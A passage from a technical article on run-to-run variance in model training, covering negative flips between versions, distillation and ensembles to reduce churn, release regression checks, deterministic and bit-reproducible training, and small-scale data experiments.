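| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

These rates look high partly because the denominator includes only the items the old model got right. Qwen3 lost 365 of its 1,245 correct answers, or 29.3%. Under the definition of Yan and colleagues, which divides by all 3,000 questions, the rate is 12.2%.

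Guessing probably explains much of the loss on MMLU-Pro. Qwen2.5 got 41.5% of the questions right. If it knew some answers and guessed among ten options on the rest, about 16% of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and a new model that also guessed would get nine in ten of those wrong. That would account for roughly half of the 29.3% loss. This fits Sheng and Lu's finding that flips on MMLU-Pro were concentrated among the questions on which the old model had been least confident, though the pattern was weaker for mathematics and code.

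These figures don't separate the effects of the developers' changes from random variation between training runs. Doing so would require running each old recipe a second time. Random variation could explain a large part of the figures, since repeated pretraining runs in PolyPythias also disagreed with each other on many multiple-choice questions.

Comparing one answer per question also misrepresents what changed between versions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions from both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of the questions became reliably easier and 10.3% reliably harder. Comparing only the single most probable answers missed 42% of these changes, and 25% of the changes it did show were noise.

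The count of reliable changes is probably too high, because Cacioli uses one margin of error for all questions and counts a difference of two answers in ten as reliable. If both versions get a question right half the time, their scores on it would differ by that much by chance about half the time. But on about 70% of the changed questions, the difference was at least four answers in ten, which sampling would rarely produce.

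An update can do much more damage when a team has built its prompt around the old version. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the prompts fixed while different versions of language models graded how well a passage answers a search query. With one prompt, exact agreement with human graders on one dataset fell from 47.9% for Qwen2.5 to 15.2% for Qwen3, then rose to 56.4% for Qwen3.5. Newer versions also got some judgements wrong that older versions had got right, even when the average improved. The regression rate between two versions of Gemini Flash Lite was 5.7%, although the newer one agreed with the human graders more often.

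To rule out noise, Yu and colleagues repeated part of the test three times with the related Gemini Flash models, and average agreement barely changed. Individual judgements could still have changed between repeats if those changes cancelled out in the average.

### Training the new model to keep correct answers

Yan and colleagues use the term "positive-congruent training" for any method that tries to lower both the error rate and the negative flip rate. The simplest method gives extra weight in the loss to training examples that the old model got right. It requires running the old model over the training data only once.

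Distillation goes further and trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. For each example, Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, write the loss as

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f_{\text{new}}(x),\,y\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(f_{\text{new}}(x),\,f_{\text{old}}(x)\big)$$

where $f$ stands for a model's output probabilities and $y$ for the correct answer. With $\alpha = 0$ the new model ignores the old one, and with $\alpha = 1$ it only copies it. The old probabilities carry more information than a label, because they also show which answers were close calls.

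Ordinary distillation trains the new model to copy the old model's mistakes as much as its correct answers. Yan and colleagues therefore designed focal distillation, which gives the imitation term six times as much weight on examples that the old model got right. They tested these methods on the pair of 18-layer classifiers described above. The table also includes ensembles, which average the outputs of several models. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

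| Training of the new version | Its error rate | Right answers broken | Old mistakes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Extra weight on what was right | 29.34% | 5.72% | 6.62% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Ensembles of 16 for both versions | 25.98% | 1.70% | 1.79% |

Focal distillation prevented almost two thirds of the negative flips, but it also prevented two thirds of the fixes. The lost fixes mattered little in this experiment, because both versions had the same recipe and the fixes were only luck. They matter more in a real upgrade. When Yan and colleagues moved to the 50-layer network, ordinary retraining broke 4.9% of the answers and fixed 9.3%. Focal distillation broke 2.9% and fixed 6.6%, so it reduced new mistakes by 2.0 percentage points but left 2.7 points more of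 the old ones. This is worthwhile only if a new mistake does at least a third more harm than an old one left unfixed.

Extra weight gave inconsistent results. In the upgrade to 50 layers, it lowered the error rate to 24.4% and negative flips to 3.8%. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, it raised the error rate from 41.1% to 45.5% and negative flips from 7.8% to 11.1%. Yan and colleagues report no repeated runs, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

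The bank has to be careful with distillation because the old model labels many stolen-card messages as "general questions", and copying those outputs would preserve the error the team wants to fix. The team can turn off the imitation term for the 300 new messages and any similar old ones.

Giving more weight to the old model's correct answers can also make results worse. When Yan and colleagues raised that weight from six times to 21 times the normal amount, negative flips went back up to 6.9% and the error rate to 33.6%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a related method for adding new categories. It preserves the margins by which the model favoured the old categories, but this can leave the model poor at recognising the new ones.

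### Averaging several models

An ensemble reduces flips because the random variation between its members partly cancels. Suppose a single run has a 70% chance of sorting a certain message correctly. Two independent runs then produce a negative flip on it 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). If 15 runs vote, the majority is right 95% of the time, and the chance of a negative flip between two such groups falls to about 5%. Voting also makes some errors more consistent, because a message that single runs get right only 30% of the time will be wrong under a majority vote 95% of the time.

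Part of the benefit in the table comes from the ensembles' higher accuracy, since more accurate models make fewer mistakes. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected from two unrelated models with the same error rates. This ratio was 30% for single models and 9% for ensembles, so averaging also made the answers more consistent.

However, sixteen models take 16 times as much computation to train and run as one. The old version also has to be an ensemble, so, as Adam and colleagues point out, a team that has already released a single model can't use the method.

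An ensemble averages out only the sources of chance that differ between its members. Prastalo and Jablonka trained ensembles of five networks with different starting weights but the same resample of the data. When they repeated this on a new resample, churn was about as high as for single networks on most datasets. Giving each of the five networks its own resample, a method called bagging, cut churn by 40% to 54% on every dataset. This is consistent with the results of Yan and colleagues, whose two ensembles used the same training data, so only the other sources of chance could cause flips. The bank can use an ordinary ensemble if its data stays nearly the same, but it should consider bagging if each version trains on a new month's messages.

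Prastalo and Jablonka also propose a method that needs less computation. It trains two networks together on different resamples, penalises them for disagreeing and averages their outputs. It cut churn by a median of 65% for about twice the computation of a single network. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average but by 7.1 points on one dataset. The strength of the penalty has to suit the architecture. The setting that worked for small networks lowered the accuracy of a large pretrained image classifier by 26 points, so Prastalo and Jablonka used a weaker one for that model.

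Averaging weights instead of outputs produces a single model, which takes no more computation to run than either original. But separately trained models often have a loss barrier between them, and then their average can be much worse than either, as in the earlier example with one weight. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are less likely to have this barrier. A team can check whether averaging works by testing the averaged model, which requires no further training. Averaging a repaired model with its predecessor may undo part of the repair.

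Averaging checkpoints from a single run avoids the barrier, but all those checkpoints share that run's random variation. Prastalo and Jablonka averaged the weights over the second half of training and found no consistent reduction in churn.

### Continuing from the old checkpoint

Instead of retraining from scratch, the team can train the old model a little further on the new data. The new version then inherits most of the old one's answers, including the wrong ones. Yan and colleagues trained an image classifier on half of the photographs in ImageNet, then made new versions with all of them:

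| How they made the new version | Its error rate | Right answers broken | Old mistakes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% |
| From the old weights | 24.92% | 3.28% | 6.94% |

On 50,000 test photographs, continuing from the old weights kept 350 correct answers that would otherwise have been lost, but it also left about 985 more old mistakes uncorrected. Continuing takes much less computation if the extra training is short, which is often the main reason to do it.

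Starting two runs from the same pretrained weights gives only limited protection against negative flips. The iNaturalist classifiers started from the same weights, and the negative flip rate between two runs was still 7.8%. For language models, keeping one base model and repeating only the post-training avoids the flips that a new pretraining run would cause.

Further training can turn right answers wrong, which is called a negative flip, because each update follows the average gradient of a batch and raises the loss on any example whose own gradient points the opposite way. Adam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs of house numbers by choosing updates that did not conflict with any single example's gradient. This prevented many negative flips during training but not all of them. An answer can flip even while its loss falls. If the probability of the right answer goes from 40%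 to 42% while a rival's goes from 35% to 45%, the loss falls but the model now picks the rival. Their method also has to process all the examples at every step, which is impractical for a large dataset.

A team can limit the damage by training on a mix of old and new messages, or by changing only some of the weights, such as those in the last layer. Changing fewer weights limits how much the update can break, but also how much it can repair.

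### Keeping the old version in service

Another option is to train the new model freely and decide for each request which version should answer. In the simplest version of Adam and colleagues' method, the new model answers only when it is more confident than the old one. This combination can't produce more negative flips than the new model alone. They prove that it is also at least as accurate as the new model if both models are perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Real networks often aren't perfectly calibrated, and if the old model is confidently wrong, its answer could still be used even when the new model is right. The team also has to run both models for every request.

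When the old answers are already stored, as with the labels in a photo collection, the team can require stronger evidence before replacing one. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, estimate from all the models so far how likely each label is to be correct. They replace the stored label only if

$$\frac{P(\text{new label is right})}{P(\text{old label is right})} > \frac{\text{cost of a negative flip}}{\text{benefit of a positive flip}}$$

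If breaking a correct label does ten times as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good, a new label should replace the old one only when it is more than ten times as likely to be correct.

The evidence for language models is weak so far. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to have regressed back to the old version. They illustrated this with three combinations of update and task, and only one showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points, or about three of 164 programming problems. They had also chosen the signal for flagging likely regressions after seeing the results. In the other two cases, the old version lost about as many of the new version's correct answers as it recovered of its own.

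### A release check

Before release, a team should check both the behaviour it must keep and the total number of flips. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of regression tests, covering core tasks and past failures, whenever the model, the prompt or the documents the model draws on change. The tests should look for broken requirements, such as a weakened refusal or a new factual error, not changes in wording.

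These items should include the format of the output, because an average correctness score can miss format errors. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of Claude models in which one version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and others added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. It also reports that a database function from one model passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change in the provider's systems may have caused this, but random sampling could also explain it.

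For the bank, the check could go as follows:

1. Collect about 200 regression items, including stolen-card messages and other repaired flaws. Use only items that all five runs of the old recipe pass.
2. If the product samples its answers, draw ten answers per item from the released model and from the candidate.
3. Count the negative flips from the released model to each of the other four old runs on the 10,000 ordinary messages, and set the limit from those counts.
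4. Count the negative flips from the released model to the candidate, in total and for each category of message.
5. Block the release if the total is over the limit or if an essential item fails repeatedly. Have a person read the flipped messages in either case.

The selection rule in step 1 prevents a bias against every new model. If the bank kept every item that the released model passed, it would include some that the model passed by luck. For an item that the recipe gets right in 70% of runs, 30% of retrained models would fail even if the recipe had not changed.

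With ten answers per item, a team can tell a real decline from noise. Suppose the released model passes an item ten times out of ten and the candidate passes it six times. If the two were equally reliable, all four failures would come from the candidate only 4% of the time. With 200 items, a few such false alarms are likely, so the team should draw more answers for the items that look worse. Cacioli estimates that three answers per item are enough for high reliability across a whole benchmark, but that figure depends on the many items that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. A model that gets an item right half the time would still pass it three times in a row one time in eight.

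Suppose the negative flip rates from the released model to the other four old runs are 3.8%, 4.1%, 4.4% and 3.7%. The average is 4.0% and the standard deviation is 0.32 points. If the rates are normally distributed, another run of the unchanged recipe would stay below 4.8% about 95% of the time, so 4.8% is the limit in step 3. This calculation uses a multiplier of 2.35 and allows for the uncertainty in averaging only four comparisons. A candidate at 4.6% passes, while one at 6% fails and has probably broken something that retraining alone would not have.

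A stricter limit of 3% would make the bank reject almost every retrained model, including those from its old recipe, without making the product more stable. If 400 broken messages in 10,000 are too many, the bank has to reduce that number with distillation, an ensemble or continued training, and then measure a new limit for that method. Requiring every regression item to pass would also reject most harmless retrainings. If each of 200 items has a 1% chance of failing in any run, 87% of harmless retrainings will fail at least one. The bank should reserve that rule for a few items where a single failure would do serious harm.

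Rare categories need their own limits on new errors, because an overall limit can miss them. If loan enquiries make up 2% of the bank's messages, a new version could start getting half of them wrong and add only one percentage point to the overall rate of new errors. Predictions for rare categories can also be less stable. In the three most unbalanced of Prastalo and Jablonka's datasets, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable as those for the common one.

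Automated tools can run such checks. *Alteron* (2026) describes one that compares versions of text classifiers and flags any drop beyond a threshold that the team sets in advance. Over three successive updates, including a retraining and a distillation, it flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Unless the threshold is based on reruns of the unchanged training recipe, some of the flags may only reflect run-to-run variation.

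## Making a training run repeatable

The bank's release check is based on the assumption that every retraining gives a different model. A team can also try to remove the variation, so that the same recipe with the same seeds always gives bit-for-bit identical weights. Then, if the loss jumped without warning at step 40,000 of a long run, the team could reproduce the jump and look for its cause.

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish deterministic training from reproducible training, which people often confuse. Training is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is reproducible, in their stricter sense, if it gives bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware, such as two models of GPU. The deterministic mode in most training libraries doesn't make training reproducible in this sense. Reproducibility requires specially written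 arithmetic and far more resources.

### The steps in order

To make training deterministic, a team has to do six things:

1. Seed every random number generator.
2. Save the state of the data loader and the update rule with each checkpoint.
3. Keep the software and hardware the same.
4. Choose deterministic operations.
5. Fix the order in which the GPUs add up their results.
6. Train twice and compare the weights bit by bit.

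A training program usually has several random number generators, for example in the programming language, the numerical library and each GPU. If the team forgets to seed one, the starting weights or the first batches of two runs will usually differ. A mistake that is harder to spot involves Python's built-in hash function, which changes every time a program starts. A program that uses it to turn a file name into a seed will shuffle the data differently at each launch. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this with a standard hash that never changes. They also compute each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, so that splitting the work differently doesn't change the numbers.

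An incomplete checkpoint causes no trouble until the first restart, when the run departs from the path it would have taken without a break. For their model Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues save how many documents the run has used from each source, the state of the generator that picks the next source, and the text left over from the last document. A team can test its own checkpoints by training once for 200 steps without a break and once for 100 steps, a restart and another 100 steps, then comparing the final weights.

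Changing the software or hardware can change a run's results because two correct programs can round differently. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product first, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it does both operations in one instruction and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. Compilers choose between these methods automatically, and the choice can differ between types of hardware. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, therefore recommends keeping the same software image, library versions, number of GPUs and division of work. If an upgrade changes the rounding, two runs from before the upgrade still match each other, but a run from after it matches neither.

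The fourth step is to turn off automatic tuning and replace operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Summers and Dinneen note that no seed controls this kind of nondeterminism in NVIDIA's low-level library, and a developer can only switch it on or off.

Even a switch labelled "deterministic" may not cover every operation. AMD found that its two main switches didn't control the custom GPU code written for the language model DeepSeek-V4. With both switches on, two parts of that code still gave different results between runs, though only in the backward pass. AMD's developers now keep a list of every such piece of code, and an automatic test fails if someone adds a piece without listing it. The configuration that did repeat exactly needs so much memory that it works only on short texts, so AMD describes it as a tool for checking correctness, not a way to train.

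The fifth step applies when several GPUs share a batch. Each GPU computes gradients for its own examples, and the GPUs then add these together. AMD's deterministic mode makes them use the same communication pattern every time. Donaghy and colleagues combine the results from four machines in fixed pairs, as (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄). If two runs match on one GPU but not on eight, the gradient sum across GPUs is a likely cause.

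### Checking the weights

Comparing loss curves is a poor way to check whether two runs are identical. Chang and colleagues started three pretraining runs from the same weights with the same seed, but without deterministic settings. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed between any two runs, though only by about 2.5 parts in a million overall. By step 100 the weights were about 2% apart. The training log printed the loss to four digits, and those digits didn't differ until somewhere between steps 7 and 26, so a team that compared only the first five losses would have wrongly concluded that its training was deterministic. AMD's tests of DeepSeek-V4 compared printed losses, which is a weaker check than comparing weights.

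A better check computes a hash of all the weights, a short code that almost certainly changes if any bit does. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes training each medical image model twice and comparing the hashes. A mismatch shows that the runs differ but not where the difference began. For that, the team can save hashes of the starting weights, of each batch and of the weights after each step:

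| First difference between two runs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The starting weights | A generator without a fixed seed |
| The first batch | The shuffling of the data |
| The weights after one step | A nondeterministic operation, unseeded dropout or the sum across GPUs |
| The first step after a restart | A checkpoint that lacks part of the state |
| The first step after an upgrade | New software or hardware that rounds differently |

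### What determinism costs

In 2021, Summers and Dinneen put the cost of making NVIDIA's library deterministic at about 15% in speed. A year later, Zhuang and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the network and the GPU. The table gives the GPU time for deterministic training as a multiple of the time for ordinary training:

| GPU | Ten common image networks | Small network with large (7 × 7) filters |
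|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 1.01 to 2.11 | 7.46 |
| V100 (2017) | 1.01 to 1.85 | 2.41 |
| T4 (2018) | 1.01 to 1.96 | 1.96 |

In the largest slowdown that Zhuang and colleagues report, deterministic mode took 746% of the normal time. That is 646% extra, though they describe it as an overhead of up to 746%. It occurred on the oldest GPU tested, with an unusual network. Deterministic mode was slow because it limited the software to a few ways of doing the calculations instead of letting it find the fastest.

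Replacing only the operations whose results vary between runs can slow training much less. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning*, rewriting the backward pass of one operation added about 1% to training time, while PyTorch's general deterministic setting added 20 to 30%.

For large language models, the main slowdown from deterministic training comes from the backward pass of attention. Other operations can be made deterministic with little slowdown in typical training. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, report that making this backward pass deterministic lowers its speed by up to 37.9%, because parts of the GPU have to wait for their turn to add. If the pass takes a fifth of the time in each training step, a slowdown of that size makes the whole step about 12% longer. Qiang and colleagues made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster by reordering the work so that parts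 of the GPU wait less. In the best case, that would reduce the increase in step time to about 5%.

For a reinforcement learning run to be repeatable, the program that generates the model's answers must also be deterministic. In September 2025, Thinking Machines released batch-invariant versions of the main operations, meaning that they add numbers in the same order however many requests the server handles together. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead was about 61.5% at first. It fell to about 34% when the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted these operations. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes that work, which also made whole reinforcement learning runs repeatable.

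Batch-invariant operations can still give different results when the number of GPUs that share a matrix multiplication changes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents operations that remove this dependence, so that the program that generates answers and the one that trains on them compute identical probabilities. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) has the same aim and cites an NVIDIA guide to deterministic pretraining at scale.

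Getting the same bits on different hardware is much more expensive. Donaghy and colleagues compared the speed of their system with ordinary PyTorch training on machines with eight GPUs each, in thousands of tokens per second:

| Training system | One machine | Six machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 16-bit | 288 | 1,136 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 23.6 | 129 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 42.1 | 217 |
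| Reproducible, 8-bit, with a hash of the weights at every step | 40.0 | 169 |

They put the overhead at roughly a factor of five, comparing the ordinary system with the 8-bit one on six machines. But the released model was trained with a hash at every step, which raises the factor to 6.7. At equal precision and without the hashes, the factor is 8.8. Partly because of this overhead, they trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scores lower on standard benchmarks.

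Developers disagree about when deterministic training is worth its drawbacks. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that it is becoming standard practice in industry. AMD recommends it for debugging and validation but not for production runs. A team that follows AMD's advice can't exactly replay a failure from a production run. Switching to deterministic mode changes the rounding, so the new run may not fail.

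### Whether fixed seeds are enough

Fixing the seeds takes almost no effort, but two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a team that does so can skip the other steps.

Dufour and colleagues retrained their image generator 24 times with every seed fixed. The spread in FID was about a tenth as large as when everything varied, so rounding could account for only about 1% of the variance. Drawing new images from a single model changed the score more than these retrainings did. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the variation comes from the intended random draws.

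Chang and colleagues had earlier found that safety-trained models from different pretraining runs fail on different requests. They pretrained one of their language models twice more with its original seed, and both new runs started from exactly the original weights. After safety training, the failure patterns of models from separate runs with the same seed had a correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from the same run.

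Reusing the seed closed only about 18% of the gap between separate runs and a shared run. On harmless requests, models with a shared seed were slightly less alike than those without one (0.819 against 0.851). A change of hardware doesn't seem to explain this. The two new runs used the same type of GPU, yet they resembled each other only slightly more than the first resembled the original, and that difference could be due to chance.

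Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. FID is one number for a whole set of images, and two different models can have the same score, while Chang and colleagues compared behaviour on thousands of separate requests. But the weights show that the runs themselves also behaved differently. If two lists of weights have the same length $\|w\|$ as vectors and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, their distance is

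$$\frac{\|w - w'\|}{\|w\|} = \sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

Unrelated lists have a cosine near zero, which puts them about 1.41 apart. Chang and colleagues' language models ended 1.42 apart when trained with different seeds. The first rerun with the original seed ended 1.34 from the original, so rounding had separated the two almost completely. The image generators trained with the same seeds were typically only 0.05 to 0.06 apart, although one run reached 0.33.

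Even the language models' average loss showed no sign of being more stable with the shared seed, though there were only two reruns. For most of training, their losses differed from the average of the three original runs by up to 0.008 and 0.011, about as much as the original runs themselves did (up to 0.008).

It is unclear why rounding mattered so much more in one system than in the other. Xin's experiments with small language models suggest that architecture and arithmetic precision could both contribute. Image classifiers have behaved more like Chang and colleagues' language models. For one ImageNet classifier trained by Zhuang and colleagues, two runs with fixed seeds disagreed on 14.7% of the test photographs because of rounding alone, compared with 14.9% when only the seeds varied.

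Fixed seeds work much better in post-training. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of 12 models with the same base models and seeds. They again did not use deterministic settings, and they divided the work differently among the GPUs. After correction for sampling noise, the failure patterns of the original and retrained models had a correlation of 0.9999. Even so, the share of requests that a model refused changed by up to 2.2 percentage points on individual test sets.

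A team can check how much fixing the seeds reduces variation in its own training recipe by training twice with the same seeds and once with different ones, then comparing how often each pair of models disagrees on test items. With thousands of items, disagreement rates give a much clearer answer than the three models' overall scores.

### What a repeatable run can establish

Repeatability is most useful for finding errors in the training system. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues point out in *OpGuard* that a software bug or a faulty chip can corrupt a calculation long before anyone notices, and that comparing the loss with that of another run gives little idea of where the fault began. Their method aligns runs bit by bit. If two runs should be identical, the search for the fault can start at the first operation that gives a different result.

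With deterministic training, the bank could restart from the last checkpoint before step 40,000. If the loss jumps again at the same step, the cause lies in the data, the settings or the software. If it doesn't, a temporary hardware fault is a likely explanation. The team can also test a change meant to tidy the program without altering its arithmetic. Short runs before and after the change should give the same hash, and if they don't, the arithmetic has changed.

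Donaghy and colleagues encountered this kind of failure while developing Open-1B. After about 2,000 steps, the gradient in the first part of the network grew to more than 1,000. They replaced one component at a time and ruled out the attention code, the data order and the learning rate. The failure disappeared when they replaced the component that rounds weights to 8 bits. Each replacement also changed the course of training, so the failure could have disappeared by luck, but this is unlikely because the difference was very large and they could explain how the rounding component made the gradient grow.

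Exact repeatability also lets outsiders audit a model. Donaghy and colleagues publish a hash for each step of Open-1B's pretraining. An auditor can replay a step on one ordinary computer, which does each GPU's work in turn and adds the results in the original order. If the hashes match, the developers ran that step as declared.

The audit can detect changes only in the steps it checks. The run had 80,957 steps, and if the developers had secretly used different data in just one of them, checking a random 1% of steps would have a 1% chance of catching it. If they had done so in 100 steps, the chance of catching at least one would be 63%. Even small changes matter because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, a few training examples can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. A complete audit would still show only that the model came from the published data and recipe, and that data may be biased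 or harmful.

Repeatability is much less useful for finding out whether a change to the training recipe helped. A run's score is the recipe's average score plus a random deviation, and determinism keeps that deviation the same only when a team reruns the same recipe with the same seed. Any edit to the recipe produces a new deviation, because training can amplify even a one-bit change in one weight.

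Reordering the training data can change the finished model even when the order makes no mathematical difference. Zhuang and colleagues trained small image classifiers on a TPU, a Google processor designed to repeat its calculations exactly, and varied only the order of the photographs. In one version they put all 50,000 photographs into a single batch, so every update averaged over the same photographs. The finished models still gave different predictions, because reordering the photographs changed the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Adding new examples to the training data is a much larger disturbance.

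Suppose the bank had used deterministic training for its first comparison and got 70% with the old recipe and 78% with the new one. If it repeated each run five times with the same seed, it would get the same score every time. The ten runs would contain no more information than the first two, so the 95% interval for the effect would still be −0.6 to 16.6 points, even though the measured noise floor would be zero and the 8-point gain would look certain. To learn whether the messages help in general, the bank has to change the seeds.

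The team can use a different seed for each run and still make every run deterministic, so that it can replay any result that looks odd. If determinism adds 25% to the cost, four such runs cost as much as five ordinary ones. With the bank's noise floor of 3.1 points, the standard error of a comparison rises from 2.0 points with five ordinary runs per recipe to 2.2 with four deterministic ones. If the team can't accept that loss of precision, it can leave deterministic mode off for comparisons and use it only for the run that produces the released model, which it is most likely to have to debug or explain later.

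## Improving a model that is too expensive to train twice

The bank can train its message sorter ten times if it has to, but a laboratory that pretrains a large language model usually does so only once. The laboratory then has one score on each test and can't see how much that score would vary between runs. If the model has a flaw, the laboratory can't tell whether the recipe always produces that flaw or this run produced it by chance.

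*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open language models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes models with 3.7, 7 and 32 billion weights that were pretrained on the same 22 trillion tokens, with settings scaled to each size. When a run went wrong, the developers sometimes rewound it to an earlier checkpoint. They did this once for the 3.7B model, 43 times for the 7B model and 13 times for the 32B model. The 7B and 32B models trained on identical batches, so the data order alone doesn't explain the 7B model's extra rewinds. Its settings may have been unstable, or the run may have been unlucky, and one run per size isn't enough to tell which.

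### What repeated runs cost

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. Each run used 256 A100 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 GPU-hours, so the ten runs took about 153,000 GPU-hours.

Those are small models by current standards. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights each token passes through times the number of tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model has 23.6 billion active weights and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, so by this estimate pretraining it once took about 240 times as much computation as one of these runs.

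The table shows how much the ten models differed, in percentage points. The last column is the usual error bar for one model's score.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation across runs | Usual error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
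| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

A team with a single large run can't always use the error bar as an upper limit on the noise floor. That would have worked for the first four benchmarks but not for the last two, where the spread is too large to come from independent errors, so the runs really did differ. On MMLU, where the models were still guessing, the cause may be a preference for one answer letter, which makes a guessing model gain or lose on many questions at once. When Madaan and colleagues had the models score the full text of each answer instead of its letter, the standard deviation fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points. All these figures are probably too low for a real retraining, because the ten runs shared one data order.

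### Testing changes on small models

Most developers can't afford to train a large model twice, so they test changes on small models first. They have to assume that what helps a small model also helps a large one.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested that assumption for the choice of pretraining data. They prepared 25 versions of the data that differed in their sources and in how strictly the text was filtered. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each version, with three seeds per size. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU-hours. At every size except the largest, they stopped the second and third seeds a quarter of the way through training. For every pair of data versions, they checked whether the one that scored better with small models also scored better with 1B models. The 1B score was an average over three seeds and ten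 multiple-choice benchmarks.

Comparing models with 150 million weights identified the right winner in about 80% of the 300 pairs, where a coin flip would get 50%. Training one of these models takes about 2% of the computation needed for a model with 1 billion weights, because it has fewer weights and trains on fewer tokens. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of a method that fits a curve to results from several small sizes and extrapolates it to 1 billion weights, but none did better for the same computation.

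The 20% of picks that were wrong have two possible causes. One version of the data may suit small models and another large ones, or the 1B result may itself be wrong. For some data versions the standard deviation between 1B runs was as high as 2 points, so an average over three seeds still has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Magnusson and colleagues found these two causes hard to separate. Many of the wrong picks are probably between data versions that perform almost equally well, so choosing the worse one does little harm.

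The choice of measure matters a great deal for small models. They solve almost no programming problems, so their scores on two programming benchmarks hardly predicted the winner. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability each model gave to the correct solution, the small models predicted the winner about 80% of the time. The same change didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

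A small trial can also pick the wrong option because its settings happen to suit that option. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a well-known web dataset with a version from which more near-duplicates had been removed. With a 125M model, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking. The team that trains the full-size model will tune the learning rate to whichever dataset it receives, so a trial that uses the same learning rate for both may not predict which dataset will work better.

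They explain the reversal with a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the loss on held-out text changes by approximately

$$-a\,\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,\eta^2$$

where $a$ measures how well the training gradient matches the gradient on the held-out text, and $b$ is the curvature along the step multiplied by the squared length of the training gradient. Suppose dataset A has a = 3 and b = 10, and dataset B has a = 2 and b = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.25 and B by 0.19. With 0.3, A lowers it by 0.45 and B by 0.51, so B now looks better.

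At a very low learning rate only $a$ matters. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times below the usual one. Across 23 versions of the data, the ranking from models with 125 million weights trained this way correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from models with 1 billion weights and settings tuned to each dataset. The method applies to choices of data. The test included no models larger than 1 billion weights, so it is uncertain how well the method works for much larger ones.

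Even a perfect small trial only estimates a change's average effect. It can't show whether the one large run was lucky, and it can miss problems that appear only in larger models. For example, the single rewind during training of the 3.7B K2-Horizon model was little indication that the 7B model would later need 43.

### Using late checkpoints to estimate the noise

One run produces many checkpoints, and their scores move up and down even near the end of training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) propose using this movement as a substitute for the variation between runs. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the scores of a run's last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores.

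They compare this with how far apart different models score. For a group of models trained with similar amounts of computation, with final scores $s_j$ and average $\bar{s}$,

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|s_j-s_k|}{\bar{s}}$$

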